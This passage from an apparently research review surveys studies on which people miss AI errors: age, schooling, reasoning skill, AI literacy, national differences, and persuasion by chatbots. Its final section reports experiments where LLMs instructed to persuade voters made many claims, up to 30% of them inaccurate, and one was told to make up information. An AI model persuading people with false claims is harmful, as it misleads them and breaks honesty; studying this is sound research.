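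Exposure could still contribute, because someone who sees more false stories, or shares more stories of every kind, will share more false ones even with average judgement. Ramos and Van Boven asked people what they would share, so they didn't measure how much people actually see or post. They also describe both studies as exploratory, so the partisan explanation still needs a test planned in advance. It is still the best of the four explanations, because it accounts for both the good test scores and the sharing.

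### Chatbots, children and teenagers

People may behave differently when they use a chatbot and nobody has told them to look for fakes. The Greek marking experiment found weak evidence that, contrary to the stereotype, teachers under 51 defer to AI more than older teachers do.

Trust may differ by age too. *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* cites a study in which Millennials found a customer service chatbot more trustworthy than Generation Z did. If trust has the same effect as in Yazan and colleagues' experiment, Millennials would accept more answers than Generation Z, both correct and incorrect, but would be no worse at telling them apart.

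In *The Illusion of Understanding*, Abdelghani, Murayama and colleagues (2025) watched 63 French pupils aged 14 to 15 use ChatGPT on six science problems. The pupils rated every answer, and the researchers separately classified each one as a clear explanation or a vague, isolated or circular one. Pupils rated 71% of the poor answers as useful, compared with 76% of the good ones. Their average d′, a measure of how well they told good answers from poor ones, was 0.07, which is indistinguishable from guessing.

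The first of those percentages probably understates how well the pupils judged the answers. They could rate an answer as no help, as general or incomplete, or as the information they needed, and the analysis counted the last two as "useful". A pupil who rightly marked a vague answer as incomplete was scored as having missed the problem. The pupils' follow-up questions are stronger evidence. Only 14 of the 63 pupils asked any, for a total of 22. Even when pupils correctly rated an answer as unsatisfactory, they followed it up less than a third of the time.

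Pupils who thought they already knew the subject were worse at judging the answers, as were those with a more positive attitude to AI. But the poor answers were mostly unhelpful rather than false, so the study is weak evidence on whether teenagers notice factual errors. The pupils also used ChatGPT 3.5, which is several generations old, and no adults did the same tasks. Adults did badly with wrong advice in the film experiments, so they may not have done much better here.

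*Children's susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence* (Langer, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compared younger children with adults. The researchers told 37 children aged 6 to 10 about a "SmartBot" and a human teacher, then asked which had produced various short texts, objects, artworks and faces. The children were right 49% of the time, no better than guessing. Adults aged 18 to 34 were right only 59% of the time, so even children who guessed would not score far below them. The test measured whether participants could identify the source, and the SmartBot's texts were not necessarily false.

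Children whose parents reported more use of technology at home did worse. That counts against the idea that growing up with devices teaches children to recognise AI, but it doesn't show that devices do harm. The sample was small and mostly well off, and the measure of use combined every kind of device, from televisions to robot toys.

These scores can't show whether children or older adults are worse at recognising AI-made images, because the experiments used different images and tasks. *Differential Vulnerability to AI-Generated Images*, published in the *Journal of Applied Gerontology* in June 2026, compares the two groups.

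### Age or generation?

A 65-year-old tested in 2025 has lived forty years longer than a 25-year-old, but was also born in 1960 instead of 2000. A single round of testing can't separate the effects of age and generation, because age is the year of the test minus the year of birth. If accuracy falls by 0.6 points with each year of age, it also rises by 0.6 points with each later year of birth. Separating the two effects requires testing the same generations again as they grow older. Even then it is difficult with AI, because the fakes will have changed between tests.

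If older people judge headlines well because they have accumulated knowledge, Generation Z will catch up, and the next group of young adults will start out behind. If the cause is a lifetime of getting news from social media, Generation Z will keep its disadvantage. The headline scores fit the first explanation fairly well. They rise by more than a point from Generation Z to Millennials and by another 0.3 to Generation X, then level off, as they would if people did most of their learning early in adulthood. The first explanation seems more likely, but the same scores would also fit a mixture of both.

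Kim and Kim's results give little support to the idea that the age gap for images exists only because today's older people have seen less AI-made material, and will disappear as people who grew up with it get older. Among phone users, how often people said they came across AI-made content accounted for only about 5% of the link between age and accuracy. Confidence accounted for about 17%, but people rated their confidence after the test, so it may reflect how hard they had found it. Nearly four-fifths of the link remained. A better measure of exposure than a five-point question might explain more. But if much of the rest comes from eyesight or slower visual processing, today's young adults will develop the same weakness. Their familiarity with the images of 2025 may also be of little use in judging those AI can produce in 2065.

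Partisan bias is harder to predict. People may become more attached to a party the longer they support it. If so, today's young adults will also become more biased as they age. Or today's older people may have formed unusually strong loyalties when they were young, in which case the difference will fade as younger generations replace them. Ramos and Van Boven's two studies both took place in 2022, so they can't distinguish between the two.

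## Do education, reasoning skill or knowledge of AI protect people?

The evidence on whether more schooling helps people judge headlines is contradictory, and any benefit seems to be small, even though schooling should help if older people judge headlines well because they know more. Reasoning skill makes a clearer difference, both with headlines and with wrong advice from a chatbot. The effect of knowing about AI is harder to assess because researchers have seldom tested whether it helps people catch errors. They have mostly studied how it relates to people's willingness to use AI and their confidence.

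### Schooling

*Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024) combined the raw data from 31 experiments in the United States. In total, 11,561 people made 256,337 judgements about whether news headlines were true, and they were right 68% of the time. More education was associated with a 0.07 increase in sensitivity (d′), a measure of how well people tell true headlines from false ones. The researchers count this as no effect (margin of error 0.00 to 0.13). More educated people were slightly more likely to call any headline true, so they did better on true headlines and worse on false ones.

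More educated people did better in two large cross-national studies, an experiment in 27 countries and a study of 66,242 people who took the Misinformation Susceptibility Test. On that test, people with no more than a high-school education scored slightly below even Generation Z.

These findings may conflict less than they seem to. An increase of 0.07 in sensitivity would raise accuracy by only about one percentage point, and an increase of 0.13 by about two. Sultan and colleagues' data can't rule out a benefit that small, but a study with six times as many people could easily detect it.

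The studies also make different comparisons. Sultan and colleagues put age, politics, reasoning skill and education into one statistical model, so their estimate for education compares people who reason equally well. If schooling helps people mainly by improving their reasoning, or if good reasoners stay in education longer, the benefit will show up in the estimate for reasoning instead. The average test scores aren't adjusted in this way. They are a better guide to who is likely to be fooled, but they don't show that more schooling would help those people.

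Response bias doesn't explain the conflict. The Misinformation Susceptibility Test has equal numbers of real and fake headlines, so a general tendency to believe or doubt does little to raise people's scores.

The United States does not seem to be an exception. *Susceptibility to misinformation about COVID-19 around the world* found that education gave no protection in Ireland, Mexico, Spain, the United Kingdom or the United States. When the researchers pooled the countries' data, more educated people were very slightly more susceptible. The study measured belief in false claims, so this result could reflect the same readiness to believe that Sultan and colleagues found among educated people.

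Language may explain part of the conflict. Everyone took the Misinformation Susceptibility Test in English, and in many countries more educated people probably read English better. That would raise their scores without making them better at judging news in their own language.

Results also depend on how researchers recruit participants. Sultan and colleagues found that sensitivity was 0.60 higher among people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk than among those recruited through Lucid, another paid research website. That difference is more than eight times the estimated effect of education. If people with little schooling who sign up for such websites are unusually capable, these experiments will underestimate the effect of education.

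The studies also used different kinds of fake headlines. AI generated the ones in the Misinformation Susceptibility Test, while most of those in the American experiments were taken from fact-checking organisations. Schooling might help more with one kind than the other, but none of these studies compared the two directly.

With health claims, the effect of education seems to depend on the claim and on how researchers score the answers. *Digital health misinformation in Southeast Asia*, a systematic review, found no single demographic profile of susceptible people. It also notes that surveys in Singapore counted "don't know" as a wrong answer. If less educated people are more willing to admit they don't know, this scoring would make them look more gullible than they are.

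Specialist training may matter more than years of schooling. *Online Health Misinformation Susceptibility Increases Health Risk Behaviors and Vaccine Hesitancy* cites evidence that nurses with a master's degree or doctorate were less susceptible to false health information online. But nurses who take further degrees may already have been more careful readers.

None of these studies tested whether education helps people notice a chatbot's mistakes. Sultan and colleagues cite research in which objective-sounding language and official-looking websites misled even professors. Chatbots use objective-sounding language by default. In the Greek marking experiment, teachers with postgraduate degrees showed the clearest sign of deferring to AI, though that evidence was weak.

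### Reasoning skill and headlines

In Sultan and colleagues' analysis, reasoning skill had an effect of 0.66 on sensitivity, more than nine times that of education. The experiments measured reasoning skill with the Cognitive Reflection Test, short puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

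*Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* also found that people who do well on such puzzles are better at separating true claims from false ones. Sultan and colleagues found that good reasoners were somewhat more inclined to call any headline false. Good reasoners were also slightly more swayed by whether a headline suited their own party, although the researchers advise caution about this result. By contrast, *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* found no link between reasoning and either tendency. Both studies suggest that good reasoners do better mainly because they can tell true from false, not just because they are more suspicious.

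### Reasoning with a chatbot that may be wrong

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used puzzles of the same kind to test for "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. Across three experiments, 1,372 people each answered seven puzzles. For most puzzles, they could choose to consult GPT-4o on the same screen. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, always with a short explanation.

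In the first experiment, the 121 people who worked alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. The 238 who had the chatbot solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when its answer was wrong.

People consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half of the puzzles, so these figures understate its influence on those who asked it. When people consulted it, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. That gives a catch rate of about 20% and a d′ of about 0.6, so people had only a limited ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

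The 79.8% figure overstates the harm, however, because many of those who followed the wrong advice would have made a mistake anyway. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure.

Of the other two experiments, one added a time limit and the other added pay and feedback. The table shows the percentage of puzzles that people got right. For the second experiment, the last two columns cover only people who used the chatbot at least twice, which makes the chatbot's effect look larger in that row than in the others.

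| Experiment | Alone | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| 2, no time limit | 46.9% | 80.0% | 20.4% |
| 2, 30 seconds per puzzle | 32.6% | 71.3% | 12.1% |
| 3, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| 3, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

The time limit made people less accurate with or without the chatbot. Among those who hardly used the chatbot, accuracy fell from 51.5% to 34.0%. Regular users who received correct answers still solved 71.3% of the puzzles under time pressure, so a reliable chatbot would have been very useful to people in a hurry. There was no clear evidence that the time limit changed how selectively people followed the chatbot's advice.

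In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. They caught 42.3% of the errors, compared with 20.0% for participants without pay or feedback, and rejected less of the good advice (7.8%, compared with 12.4%). Participants with pay and feedback were therefore much better at telling good advice from bad (a d′ of about 1.2, compared with 0.3).

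Even with pay and feedback, people followed more than half of the chatbot's wrong advice. Pay and feedback helped people working alone more than those with the chatbot, so wrong advice lowered accuracy, compared with working alone, by about 19 percentage points with pay and feedback and 12 without. The difference between those two losses is uncertain because each person answered only one puzzle alone, but the results give no reason to think that pay and feedback reduced the harm from wrong advice. Shaw and Nave always combined pay with feedback, so we can't tell from their experiment which one helped.

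### Who resists the wrong answers?

Shaw and Nave measured three characteristics that might explain why some people resist bad advice. They used a two-minute test to measure fluid intelligence, and questionnaires to measure trust in AI and need for cognition, which is how much someone enjoys effortful thinking.

The pooled analysis covered cases where people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. The table shows how the odds of following the wrong answer rather than overriding it with the right one changed with each characteristic. One standard deviation is roughly the difference between an average person and someone who scores higher than 84% of people.

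| One standard deviation more of | Odds of following the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Trust in AI | 4.4 times as high |
| Need for cognition | 54% lower |
| Fluid intelligence | 63% lower |

Trust had the most consistent effect. In the second experiment, it reliably predicted whether people followed the chatbot's advice, while fluid intelligence and need for cognition did not. But trusting people also benefited more when the chatbot was right. As in Yazan and colleagues' experiment, trust seems to affect how readily people accept advice, not how well they judge it.

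In the first experiment, people with higher fluid intelligence did substantially better when the chatbot was wrong. By a rough calculation from the results, someone of average fluid intelligence would get 31.5% of those puzzles right, compared with about 47% for someone one standard deviation above average and about 19% for someone one standard deviation below. These figures probably overstate the gap a little, because the statistical model describes individuals and tends to exaggerate differences between group averages.

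That gap is much larger than any researchers have found for schooling. But the more intelligent person would still get more than half of the puzzles wrong, and would do only about as well as the average person with no chatbot. So most of the failure would remain even if everyone reasoned that well.

The protection may also be limited to problems that people can solve by thinking. Someone who can work out the price of the ball has the right answer to compare with the chatbot's. But many everyday questions to chatbots are about facts that people can't work out, such as the colour of a turtle in a film they haven't seen. Intelligence can help with those only by making people suspicious enough to look the answer up, which Shaw and Nave didn't test.

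### Knowing about AI

*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) found that people who know less about AI are usually keener to use it, though most people expect the opposite. The study tested people's knowledge with multiple-choice questions, whereas many earlier studies had asked people to rate their own knowledge.

In one of their studies, 1,006 US adults said whether they would prefer a human or an AI to do tasks such as training new employees or inventing a funny story. For each extra correct answer on a 25-question test of AI knowledge, people's preferences were on average 0.10 points closer to the human on a seven-point scale. In another study, of 401 people, those who knew less about AI reported using AI tools more often over the previous six months, but knowledge accounted for only about 7% of the variation in use.

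Tully and colleagues argue that people who know less about AI are more receptive to it because it seems more magical to them. These people were more receptive even though they rated AI as less capable than others did and feared its effects more. The pattern reversed for tasks that don't seem to need human qualities, where people who knew more about AI were more willing to use it.

Careless answering could produce part of this pattern. People who click at random will do badly on the knowledge test, and their answers on the preference scale will average out to the middle. They will therefore seem keener on AI than others where most people strongly prefer a human, and less keen than others where most people favour AI. Tully and colleagues used attention checks in most of their studies, which should have removed many of these participants. Careless answering also can't easily explain why, in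 a comparison of national surveys, people were more positive about AI in countries with less AI expertise.

People who know less about AI may come across more of its errors if they use it more, but none of this shows that they are worse at catching them. The best evidence on that question is still Yazan and colleagues' experiment, in which familiarity with AI terms and tools helped people when the chatbot was wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues consider it an open question whether people who understand how LLMs fail would be more willing to say "I don't know".

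### Do people know when they have missed an error?

Knowledge of AI could also help people judge their own performance more realistically. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) tested this in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, using 20 logic questions from the US law-school admission test. In their first experiment, 246 people had to consult ChatGPT at least once on every question, then estimated how many they had got right.

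The researchers recruited 500 people for a second experiment and analysed results from 452, of whom 245 used ChatGPT and 207 worked alone. This time, they promised a bonus for accurate estimates. The last column of the table shows the share of people's errors that their estimates failed to account for.

| Group | Estimated score | Actual score | Overestimate | Errors unaccounted for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
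| Experiment 1, ChatGPT | 16.5 | 13.0 | 3.5 | 50% |
| Experiment 2, ChatGPT | 17.1 | 13.3 | 3.8 | 57% |
| Experiment 2, alone | 13.6 | 9.7 | 3.9 | 38% |

In the second experiment, people overestimated their scores by almost four questions whether or not they used ChatGPT, so Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* gives a misleading impression of these results. People with ChatGPT made fewer errors but were unaware of a larger share of them.

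The same article quotes Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, as saying that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". The evidence for this is weak. Participants in the first experiment rated their technical understanding of AI, their ability to appraise it critically and their practical skill with it. Only technical understanding was reliably linked to overestimating their score, with a correlation of 0.21. Someone one standard deviation above average in technical understanding would overestimate by about 0.8 questions more than the average participant, who overestimated by 3.5.

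The link may not involve knowledge, because people who think highly of their own abilities will probably rate both their understanding of AI and their test results generously. Tully and colleagues' multiple-choice tests avoid this problem, but the law-school experiments did not use them. People who understand AI may therefore be more realistic about their results than people who only think they understand it.

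People don't always overestimate themselves after using AI. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted how they would do without AI on a later six-question test. On average, they did better than predicted, whether or not they had practised with AI, and the differences between groups were not statistically significant. Predicting their performance without AI may have made them more cautious. In Fernandes and colleagues' experiments, people may have counted ChatGPT's apparent competence as their own.

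Confidence matters because people use it to decide when to check an answer or ask for help. In Fernandes and colleagues' first experiment, people were 82% confident on average when they were right and 77% confident when they were wrong. If you picked one right and one wrong answer at random, the person would have been more confident about the right one only 62% of the time.

By a rough calculation, rechecking the answers people feel least sure of catches few extra errors. Suppose someone gets seven of 20 questions wrong and has time to recheck five. Rechecking the five they felt least sure of would uncover about 2.4 errors on average, compared with 1.75 if they chose five at random, and would still miss more than four.

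Shaw and Nave's participants had similar trouble. In their first experiment, people with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77%, compared with 65% for those working alone, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. People who happened to receive more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident. In the third experiment, people were as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right.

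The people who make the most errors have the most to gain from asking for help, so it matters whether they notice their errors. In Fernandes and colleagues' first experiment, the 110 lowest scorers made an average of 9.2 errors, but their estimates implied only 4.7. The 22 highest scorers made an average of 4.0 errors, but their estimates implied only 2.3. The lowest scorers had many more errors they were unaware of, but even the highest scorers were unaware of about two in five of theirs.

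## Do people in some countries catch fewer errors than in others?

People in some countries are worse at telling true claims from false ones than people in others, but the differences are modest compared with the number of errors people make in every country. Countries differ far more in how much their people say they trust AI. This reported trust poorly predicts how well people detect errors, and researchers have done little testing in the countries where it is highest.

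### News about the war in Ukraine

*Beliefs and sharing intentions of human- and AI-generated fake news* (Stefkovics and Gere, 2026) reports an experiment with about 27,000 people in 27 European countries. The researchers registered their plan in advance and collected the answers in May and June 2025. Each participant read eight short news items about the war in Ukraine. People wrote two of the real items and two of the fake ones, and GPT-4o generated the other four. For each of those four, the researchers gave GPT-4o a headline and had it produce a similar headline, a short text and a picture. Participants did not know which items came from AI.

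Participants rated 57% of the real items and 34% of the fake ones as "mostly" or "completely real". Those rates give a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.6, so people could tell real from fake, but not well. They gave these ratings to 47% of the AI-written items and 44% of the human-written ones. GPT-4o's versions were slightly more believable whether the story was true or false, so people told real from fake almost equally well in AI-written and human-written news. The gap between real and fake items was 0.51 standard deviations for AI-written news and 0.50 for human-written news.

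Discernment was weaker among women, younger people, people with less education and people who scored low on the Cognitive Reflection Test. The age and reasoning results match earlier research on headlines, and the education result supports the studies that found a benefit from schooling. In all these groups, it made little difference whether a person or an AI had written the news.

Across the 27 countries, people generally found real news more believable than fake news. The gap varied between countries, but with no clear regional pattern. Living near the war made little difference to the gap, which averaged 0.48 points on the four-point rating scale in countries that border Russia or Ukraine and 0.44 points elsewhere. Some of the variation between countries may reflect how people use the rating scale, the problem that Higham and colleagues identified, rather than how well they tell real news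 from fake.

The lack of a regional pattern is surprising because an earlier study in 19 countries found that belief in false information about the war was weaker in northern and western Europe than in the south and east. Stefkovics and Gere suggest that their news items lacked the cues, such as a news source or a political slant, that make people in different countries react differently. If so, people across Europe may judge news items without these cues about equally well but believe different things because they get their news from different places.

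### Scores in 21 countries

Differences between countries are clearer in a survey that reached beyond Europe. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, ran an online game called Truth Quest in January and February 2024. In the game, 40,765 people in 21 countries each judged 28 claims as true or false (Lesher, Pawelec and Fogarassy, 2024, *The OECD Truth Quest Survey*). The claims looked like social media posts and covered health, the environment and international affairs. About 2,000 people took part in each country, with quotas for age, gender, education, income and region.

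On average, people judged 60% of the claims correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Finland scored highest (66%) and Brazil lowest (54%). If every country did as well as Finland, the average error rate would fall from 40% to 34%, so people would still make about 85% of the mistakes they make now.

National averages also hide large differences within countries. Americans under 35 scored 53%, the lowest of any age group in any of the countries, while Americans over 45 scored 61%.

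A high score doesn't always mean that people are good at telling true from false. Lesher and colleagues sorted the claims into six types: true claims, disinformation, misinformation, propaganda, satire and facts in a misleading context. Only one type was true, so someone who doubted everything would score very well. The table separates the ability to recognise false claims from a tendency to doubt everything. For Finland and Japan, the share of false claims recognised is an estimate that gives each type equal weight.

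| | Score | True claims recognised | False claims recognised | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 66% | 56% | 68% | 0.6 |
| Japan | 62% | 51% | 64% | 0.4 |
| Average of 21 countries | 60% | 56% | 61% | 0.4 |

Japan scored above average only because people there were more inclined to call a claim false, whereas people in Finland were better than average at telling true claims from false ones. People in Brazil were worse at this, with a d′ of about 0.2 by a similar estimate.

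About a third of the difference between Finland's and Brazil's scores comes from satire, which 82% of people in Finland recognised as false, compared with 57% in Brazil. Satire often depends on local humour and may be harder to recognise in translation. The researchers also tested the claims in English on people in the United States before choosing which to use, so the claims may have suited some countries better than others.

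Another possible cause is where people get their news. Countries where more people often get news from social media tended to score lower, and in Brazil, Colombia and Mexico more than 85% of people get news there at least sometimes. This pattern doesn't show that social media caused the low scores. In the United Kingdom, people who trusted news on social media a lot scored 14 points lower than those who didn't trust it at all, but in Brazil and Colombia the difference was only about 3 points.

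A smaller study found no general difference between four European countries in how likely people thought headlines were to be true. In *The ability to detect and likelihood to disseminate fake headlines*, Montolio and Riambau (2025) asked about 800 people in Germany, Ireland, Poland and Spain to rate that likelihood from 0% to 100%. None of the headlines were AI-made. The comparison combined the ratings of all the headlines, so it shows whether people in one country are more inclined to believe headlines, not whether they are better at telling true from false.

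On average, participants in Spain and Ireland rated true headlines about 11 points higher than false ones, compared with 10 points in Germany and 7 in Poland. The largest difference between countries was therefore about 4 points, which is small given that the standard deviation of individual answers was more than 30 points.

### Are AI-made claims easier to judge?

Truth Quest and the 27-country experiment had different results for AI-made claims. In Truth Quest, people judged 68% of these claims correctly. They recognised 74% of AI-made disinformation as false, compared with 64% of human-made disinformation, and 63% of AI-written true claims as true, compared with 56% of human-written ones. These rates give a d′, a measure of how well people tell true claims from false ones, of about 1.0 for AI-made claims and 0.5 for human-made ones. In the 27-country experiment, Stefkovics and Gere found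 almost no difference between the two.

The main reason is probably that Stefkovics and Gere had GPT-4o write its own versions of existing stories, so the AI-made and human-made fakes contained much the same false claims. In Truth Quest, GPT-4 wrote new claims, while the human-made falsehoods came from fact-checkers' collections. Fact-checkers tend to pick claims that are plausible enough to spread, and GPT-4's falsehoods had not been selected this way. Lesher and colleagues also suggest that ChatGPT's safeguards against producing falsehoods may have made its false claims easier to spot.

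Truth Quest included only 12 AI-made claims, two true and two false on each topic, so a few obvious ones could account for much of the result. People correctly judged 77% of the AI-made claims about the environment and 75% of those about health, but only 53% of those about international affairs, which is about five points lower than for human-made claims on the same topic. The war in Ukraine is also an international affairs topic, although Truth Quest left it out as too familiar or controversial. So neither study found that AI-made claims were easier to judge on the topics where the two studies are most alike.

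In June 2023, Song, Santos Silva and colleagues (2025, *Trust in Disinformation Narratives*) showed 1,601 people in Spain and the United Kingdom three fake stories each, about electric cars, the definition of "woman" and COVID-19 vaccines. Overall, these participants also trusted ChatGPT's stories about as much as those written by humans, though the effect of the author varied with the topic and slant. Because every story was fake, the experiment can't show whether people in either country were better at telling true from false.

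The ranking of countries also changes when AI writes the claims. Brazil and Colombia had low overall scores in Truth Quest but were among the best at recognising AI-made true claims, while Finland was among the worst. This may reflect response bias, but it also makes the overall ranking an unreliable guide to how people in each country judge AI-made claims.

### Trust in AI

Surveys of trust show much wider gaps between countries. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), a study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues asked more than 48,000 people in 47 countries how willing they were to trust AI. The survey ran from November 2024 to January 2025, according to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025). The share who were willing ranged from 79% in Nigeria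 to 25% in Finland, and averaged 57% in emerging economies and 39% in advanced ones.

The 2025 Edelman Trust Barometer, a survey by a public relations firm, found that 87% of people in China trust AI, compared with 32% in the United States (cited in Chen, Lai and colleagues, 2026, *See, trust, and interact*). Gillespie and colleagues' figure for China was 68%. The 19-point gap between the two surveys suggests that the results depend heavily on how researchers ask the question and whom they ask.

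Differences in trust don't show that Nigerians miss far more AI errors than Finns do, because trust in AI didn't consistently match performance in Truth Quest. Finland had the highest score and the least trust, while Brazil had the lowest score and more than half of its people were willing to trust AI. But more than half of Norwegians were also willing to trust AI, and Norway was among the best performers. In Japan, only 28% of people were willing to trust AI, but their ability to tell true claims from false ones was about average.

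Truth Quest measured attitudes and ability in the same people, which allows a more direct comparison. Those who expected AI to have a positive impact on their lives judged 59% of claims correctly, and those who disagreed judged 60% correctly. Expecting to benefit from AI isn't quite the same as trusting it, but if optimism about AI made people gullible, the optimists should have done noticeably worse.

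Attitudes to AI did matter when a label stated that AI had written a claim. The researchers put this label on true claims that people had written. Of participants with a positive view of AI, 59% believed the labelled claim, compared with 52% of those with a negative view. In Finland, the figures were 69% and 48%. Distrust therefore led some people to reject something true. A person's view of AI affected how readily they believed something that seemed to come from AI, but not how well they judged claims in general.

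Trust also changes too quickly to be a good measure of skill at spotting errors. In the 17 countries that Gillespie and colleagues surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, the share of people willing to rely on AI fell from 52% to 43%. In Japan, it fell from 43% to 21%, and people's skill is very unlikely to have changed that much in two years.

The surveys also measure more than belief in what an AI says. Gillespie and colleagues count willingness to share personal data as part of trust. Someone who refuses to give a chatbot their medical records may therefore seem distrustful, even if they believe everything it tells them.

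Asking people to rate their own ability doesn't show which countries catch more errors. In Truth Quest, people who were confident that they could recognise false content scored 61%, and those who were not scored 60%. In Gillespie and colleagues' survey, 74% of people in emerging economies said they could use AI effectively, compared with 51% in advanced economies. The survey didn't test them, so the difference could reflect greater skill or greater confidence.

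Trust may still affect how many errors people accept. As in Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people in high-trust countries may accept more of an AI's answers, right or wrong, even if they are just as good at telling which are right. Whether they lose more than they gain would depend on how often the AI is wrong.

### How people read a chatbot's confidence

The language of an AI's reply can change how much people rely on it. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) recruited three groups of 45 bilingual speakers of English and either French, German or Japanese. Each person saw 60 hard geography questions, half in each language, and only the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's". For each question, they chose whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer themselves.

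When the AI sounded very confident, people relied on it 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. They also relied on it more in Japanese than in English when it sounded unsure. Japanese speakers routinely use phrases like "I think" and "maybe", so readers may not take them as a warning. Hedged answers may therefore prompt people to check them in one language but not in another.

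The same people answered in both languages, so differences in education or general trust in AI can't easily explain the result for Japanese. The result is also hard to reconcile with the trust surveys, in which Japan was one of the least trusting countries. But the participants were bilinguals from a paid research website, so they may not be typical of people in Japan.

Rathi and colleagues estimated how often people would rely on a confident wrong answer by multiplying these reliance rates by how often LLMs gave wrong answers in confident wording. For GPT-4o, the estimate was 11.7% in Japanese and 7.5% in English. More of that difference came from the LLM than from the people, because GPT-4o's confident answers were wrong more often in Japanese (14.9%, versus 11.3% in English). In German, the estimate was 9.6%, higher than in English even though people relied on confident wording slightly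 less.

These estimates are rough because they combine the LLMs' errors on exam questions with people's choices about geography questions. The experiment also doesn't show whether speakers of one language catch fewer errors, because participants never saw an answer they could have recognised as wrong.

### The countries with the least testing

Most of this evidence comes from Europe and North America. Stefkovics and Gere, Montolio and Riambau, and Song and colleagues studied people only in European countries. Of the 21 countries in Truth Quest, only Australia, Brazil, Colombia and Japan are outside Europe and North America. No African country took part, and neither did China or India, which together have more than a third of the world's people.

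In Gillespie and colleagues' survey, trust in AI was highest in Nigeria, India, Egypt, China, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Neither Truth Quest nor the 27-country experiment included any of these six countries, so those studies can't show whether people there miss more errors than people in countries where trust is lower.

Pfänder and Altay's summary covered 40 countries but was not specifically about AI. The Misinformation Susceptibility Test covered 24 countries, but only in English. In China, Chen, Lai and colleagues tested 60 pupils at a high school in Henan province. They studied how labels affected the pupils' attention to AI-made posts and trust in them, not whether the pupils noticed errors.

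The cross-national experiments also used news items and short claims rather than conversations with a chatbot, so they don't show whether people in different countries would be equally likely to notice the same wrong answer from an AI they had asked for help.

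## Are some people easier for AI to persuade?

The largest experiments on AI persuasion provide no reliable evidence that chatbots persuade people of a particular age or education level more easily. People's initial opinions matter more, as does whether they ever have a persuasive conversation with a chatbot, which seems to be rare in ordinary use.

### How persuasion experiments work

Participants usually rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talk to a chatbot instructed to persuade them, and then rate the statement again. A control group talks to a chatbot about something neutral, because ratings can change for other reasons, such as having more time to think. If average agreement rises from 50 to 60 after the persuasive conversation and from 50 to 51 in the control group, the effect is 9 points.

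That effect is an average. It doesn't show which individuals the chatbot persuaded, because nobody knows what each person would have answered without the conversation. To learn whether older people are easier to persuade than younger ones, researchers have to estimate the effect in each group and compare the two. If the groups are the same size, the margin of error for the difference between the two effects is twice the margin for the overall effect. Detecting a difference half as large as the overall effect therefore takes about 16 times as many people as detecting the overall effect.

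### Many claims, some of them false

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study, testing 19 LLMs on 76,977 UK adults and 707 political issues. The researchers told the LLMs to persuade in different ways, such as by telling stories, appealing to people's moral values or presenting facts and evidence. LLMs told to use facts moved opinions by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 points for those simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional factual claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points.

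Many of these claims were wrong. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combinations of LLM, training and instructions moved opinions by 15.9 points and produced about 22 claims per conversation, of which 30% were inaccurate. The average conversation had 5.6 claims, of which 16% were inaccurate. By a rough calculation, people heard between six and seven false claims in the most persuasive conversations and about one in the average conversation.

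The falsehoods don't seem to explain why these conversations were so persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). Once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims, conversations with more false claims were no more persuasive. Instructing one LLM to make up information didn't make it more persuasive either, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised its share of false claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

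Tailoring the arguments to each person increased their persuasive effect by an average of only 0.4 points. Some LLMs received people's initial opinions and reasons, and in the later experiments the researchers added details such as age, education, political knowledge and trust in AI. Tailoring should have helped more if people of different ages or education levels responded to very different arguments. One group could still be easier to persuade if it responded more strongly to every argument.

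Later experiments support the idea that AI persuades people by making a large number of claims. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with human persuaders, including professional canvassers and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of major international competitions. AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. Debaters who then spent about eight hours studying the AI's methods still did worse than the AI. But when the researchers limited the AI to replies of human length and speed, it did no better than these trained debaters.

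Participants in these experiments were very poor at noticing falsehoods. How strongly they felt that a persuader had lied or made things up barely correlated (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were false.

### Elections in three countries

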